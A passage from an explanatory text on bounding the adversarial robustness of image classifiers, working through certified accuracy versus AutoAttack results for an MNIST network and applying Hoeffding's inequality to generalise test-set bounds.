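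The weight $\alpha$ controls the balance. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried eight values between 0.0005 and 0.05. Lowering $\alpha$ raised accuracy both on unchanged pictures and under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then fell steeply while the other two kept rising, so the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack widened.

### One interval worked out in full

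Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues had trained for certificates, at $\epsilon = 0.3$. They give its certified accuracy as 93.32%, slightly above the 92.98% that Zhang and colleagues first reported for this budget. Its accuracy is 98.38% without an attack and 93.96% under AutoAttack. The 10,000 test pictures therefore divide as follows:

| Status | Pictures |
|---|---|
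| Wrong before any change | 162 |
| Correct, but AutoAttack finds an adversarial example | 442 |
| Undecided | 64 |
| Certified | 9,332 |

The 604 pictures in the first two groups are certainly errors. The undecided ones could add at most 64 more. Robust error on the test set is therefore between 6.04% and 6.68%.

The interval used to be much wider. Croce and Hein list the original paper's robust accuracy as 96.38%, an attack error of 3.62%. If that figure covers the full test set, 306 pictures were undecided before AutoAttack, and at least 242 of them were vulnerable. The search gap therefore made up most of the distance between the bounds, unlike in the networks without certified training. Square Attack alone achieved nearly all of the improvement. It lowered robust accuracy to 93.97%, leaving only one more picture unbroken than the full ensemble did. The two versions of APGD left 95.32%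 and 94.88%, and FAB left 96.84%. Running only the better version of APGD would have missed at least 92 vulnerable pictures.

The certificates also make it possible to rank some networks by robustness. Croce and Hein tested eight other MNIST networks at the same budget, and none kept more than 92.83% accuracy under AutoAttack. Any adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed would only lower those figures. The network with certificates has a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, so it is the most robust of the nine on this test set. The 2026 student is more robust still, by at least two pictures, because its certified accuracy of 93.98% is above the 93.96% that the older network kept under AutoAttack.

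### From test pictures to new ones

So far every bound describes a particular set of test pictures. To say something about new pictures, we need an allowance for the luck of the draw. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, gives one that holds for any error rate. If $n$ test pictures are independent draws from the same source as the new ones, and nobody used them to train or choose the network, then

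$$\Pr\big(\text{true rate} - \text{measured rate} \ge t\big) \;\le\; e^{-2nt^2}$$

and the same limit holds in the other direction. Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

| Test pictures | Allowance, one-sided 95% |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 points |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 12.2 points |

For the MNIST network, subtracting the allowance from the attack error gives a lower bound of 4.8% on robust error for new pictures, and adding it to the certified error gives an upper bound of 7.9%. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so each has a 5% chance of being wrong, and both hold together with at least 90% confidence. For 95% confidence that both hold, the allowance grows to 1.36 points and the interval becomes 4.7% to 8.0%.

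Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide allowance because it must also hold for error rates near 50%, where random variation is largest. A calculation designed for rates near 6% gives an allowance of about 0.4 points on each side, or a range of roughly 5.6% to 7.1%. If a researcher tries 100 networks on the same pictures and reports the best, the 5% risk must be spread across all 100, and the Hoeffding allowance for 10,000 pictures rises from 1.2 points to about 1.9.

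The MNIST rankings may not hold beyond this test set, because a new set of 10,000 digits could reverse a lead of 49 pictures or of two.

Results from small samples need much more caution. Liao and colleagues found that 25 of 100 pictures were provably safe for their CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues apparently tested the same residual network on all 10,000 test pictures and bounded its robust error between 77.29% and 77.60%, or a robust accuracy of about 22.5%. The difference of 2.5 points is well within the allowance of 12.2 points for 100 pictures. Croce and Hein's ImageNet results come from 1,000 pictures, for which the allowance is 3.9 points.

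For the MNIST network, the gap between attack and certificate is only 0.64 points, so sampling error is now the larger uncertainty. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Liao and colleagues tested, another 9,900 pictures would cut the allowance for sampling error from 12.2 points to 1.2, but about a tenth of the pictures would probably still be undecided.

Without certificates, attacks give only a lower bound on the robust error. The network that led the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 in April 2026 has an attack error of 26.29% on 10,000 pictures, so with 95% confidence its robust error on new pictures is at least 25.1%. The leaderboard gives no certificates for this network, so these results give no upper bound below 100%.
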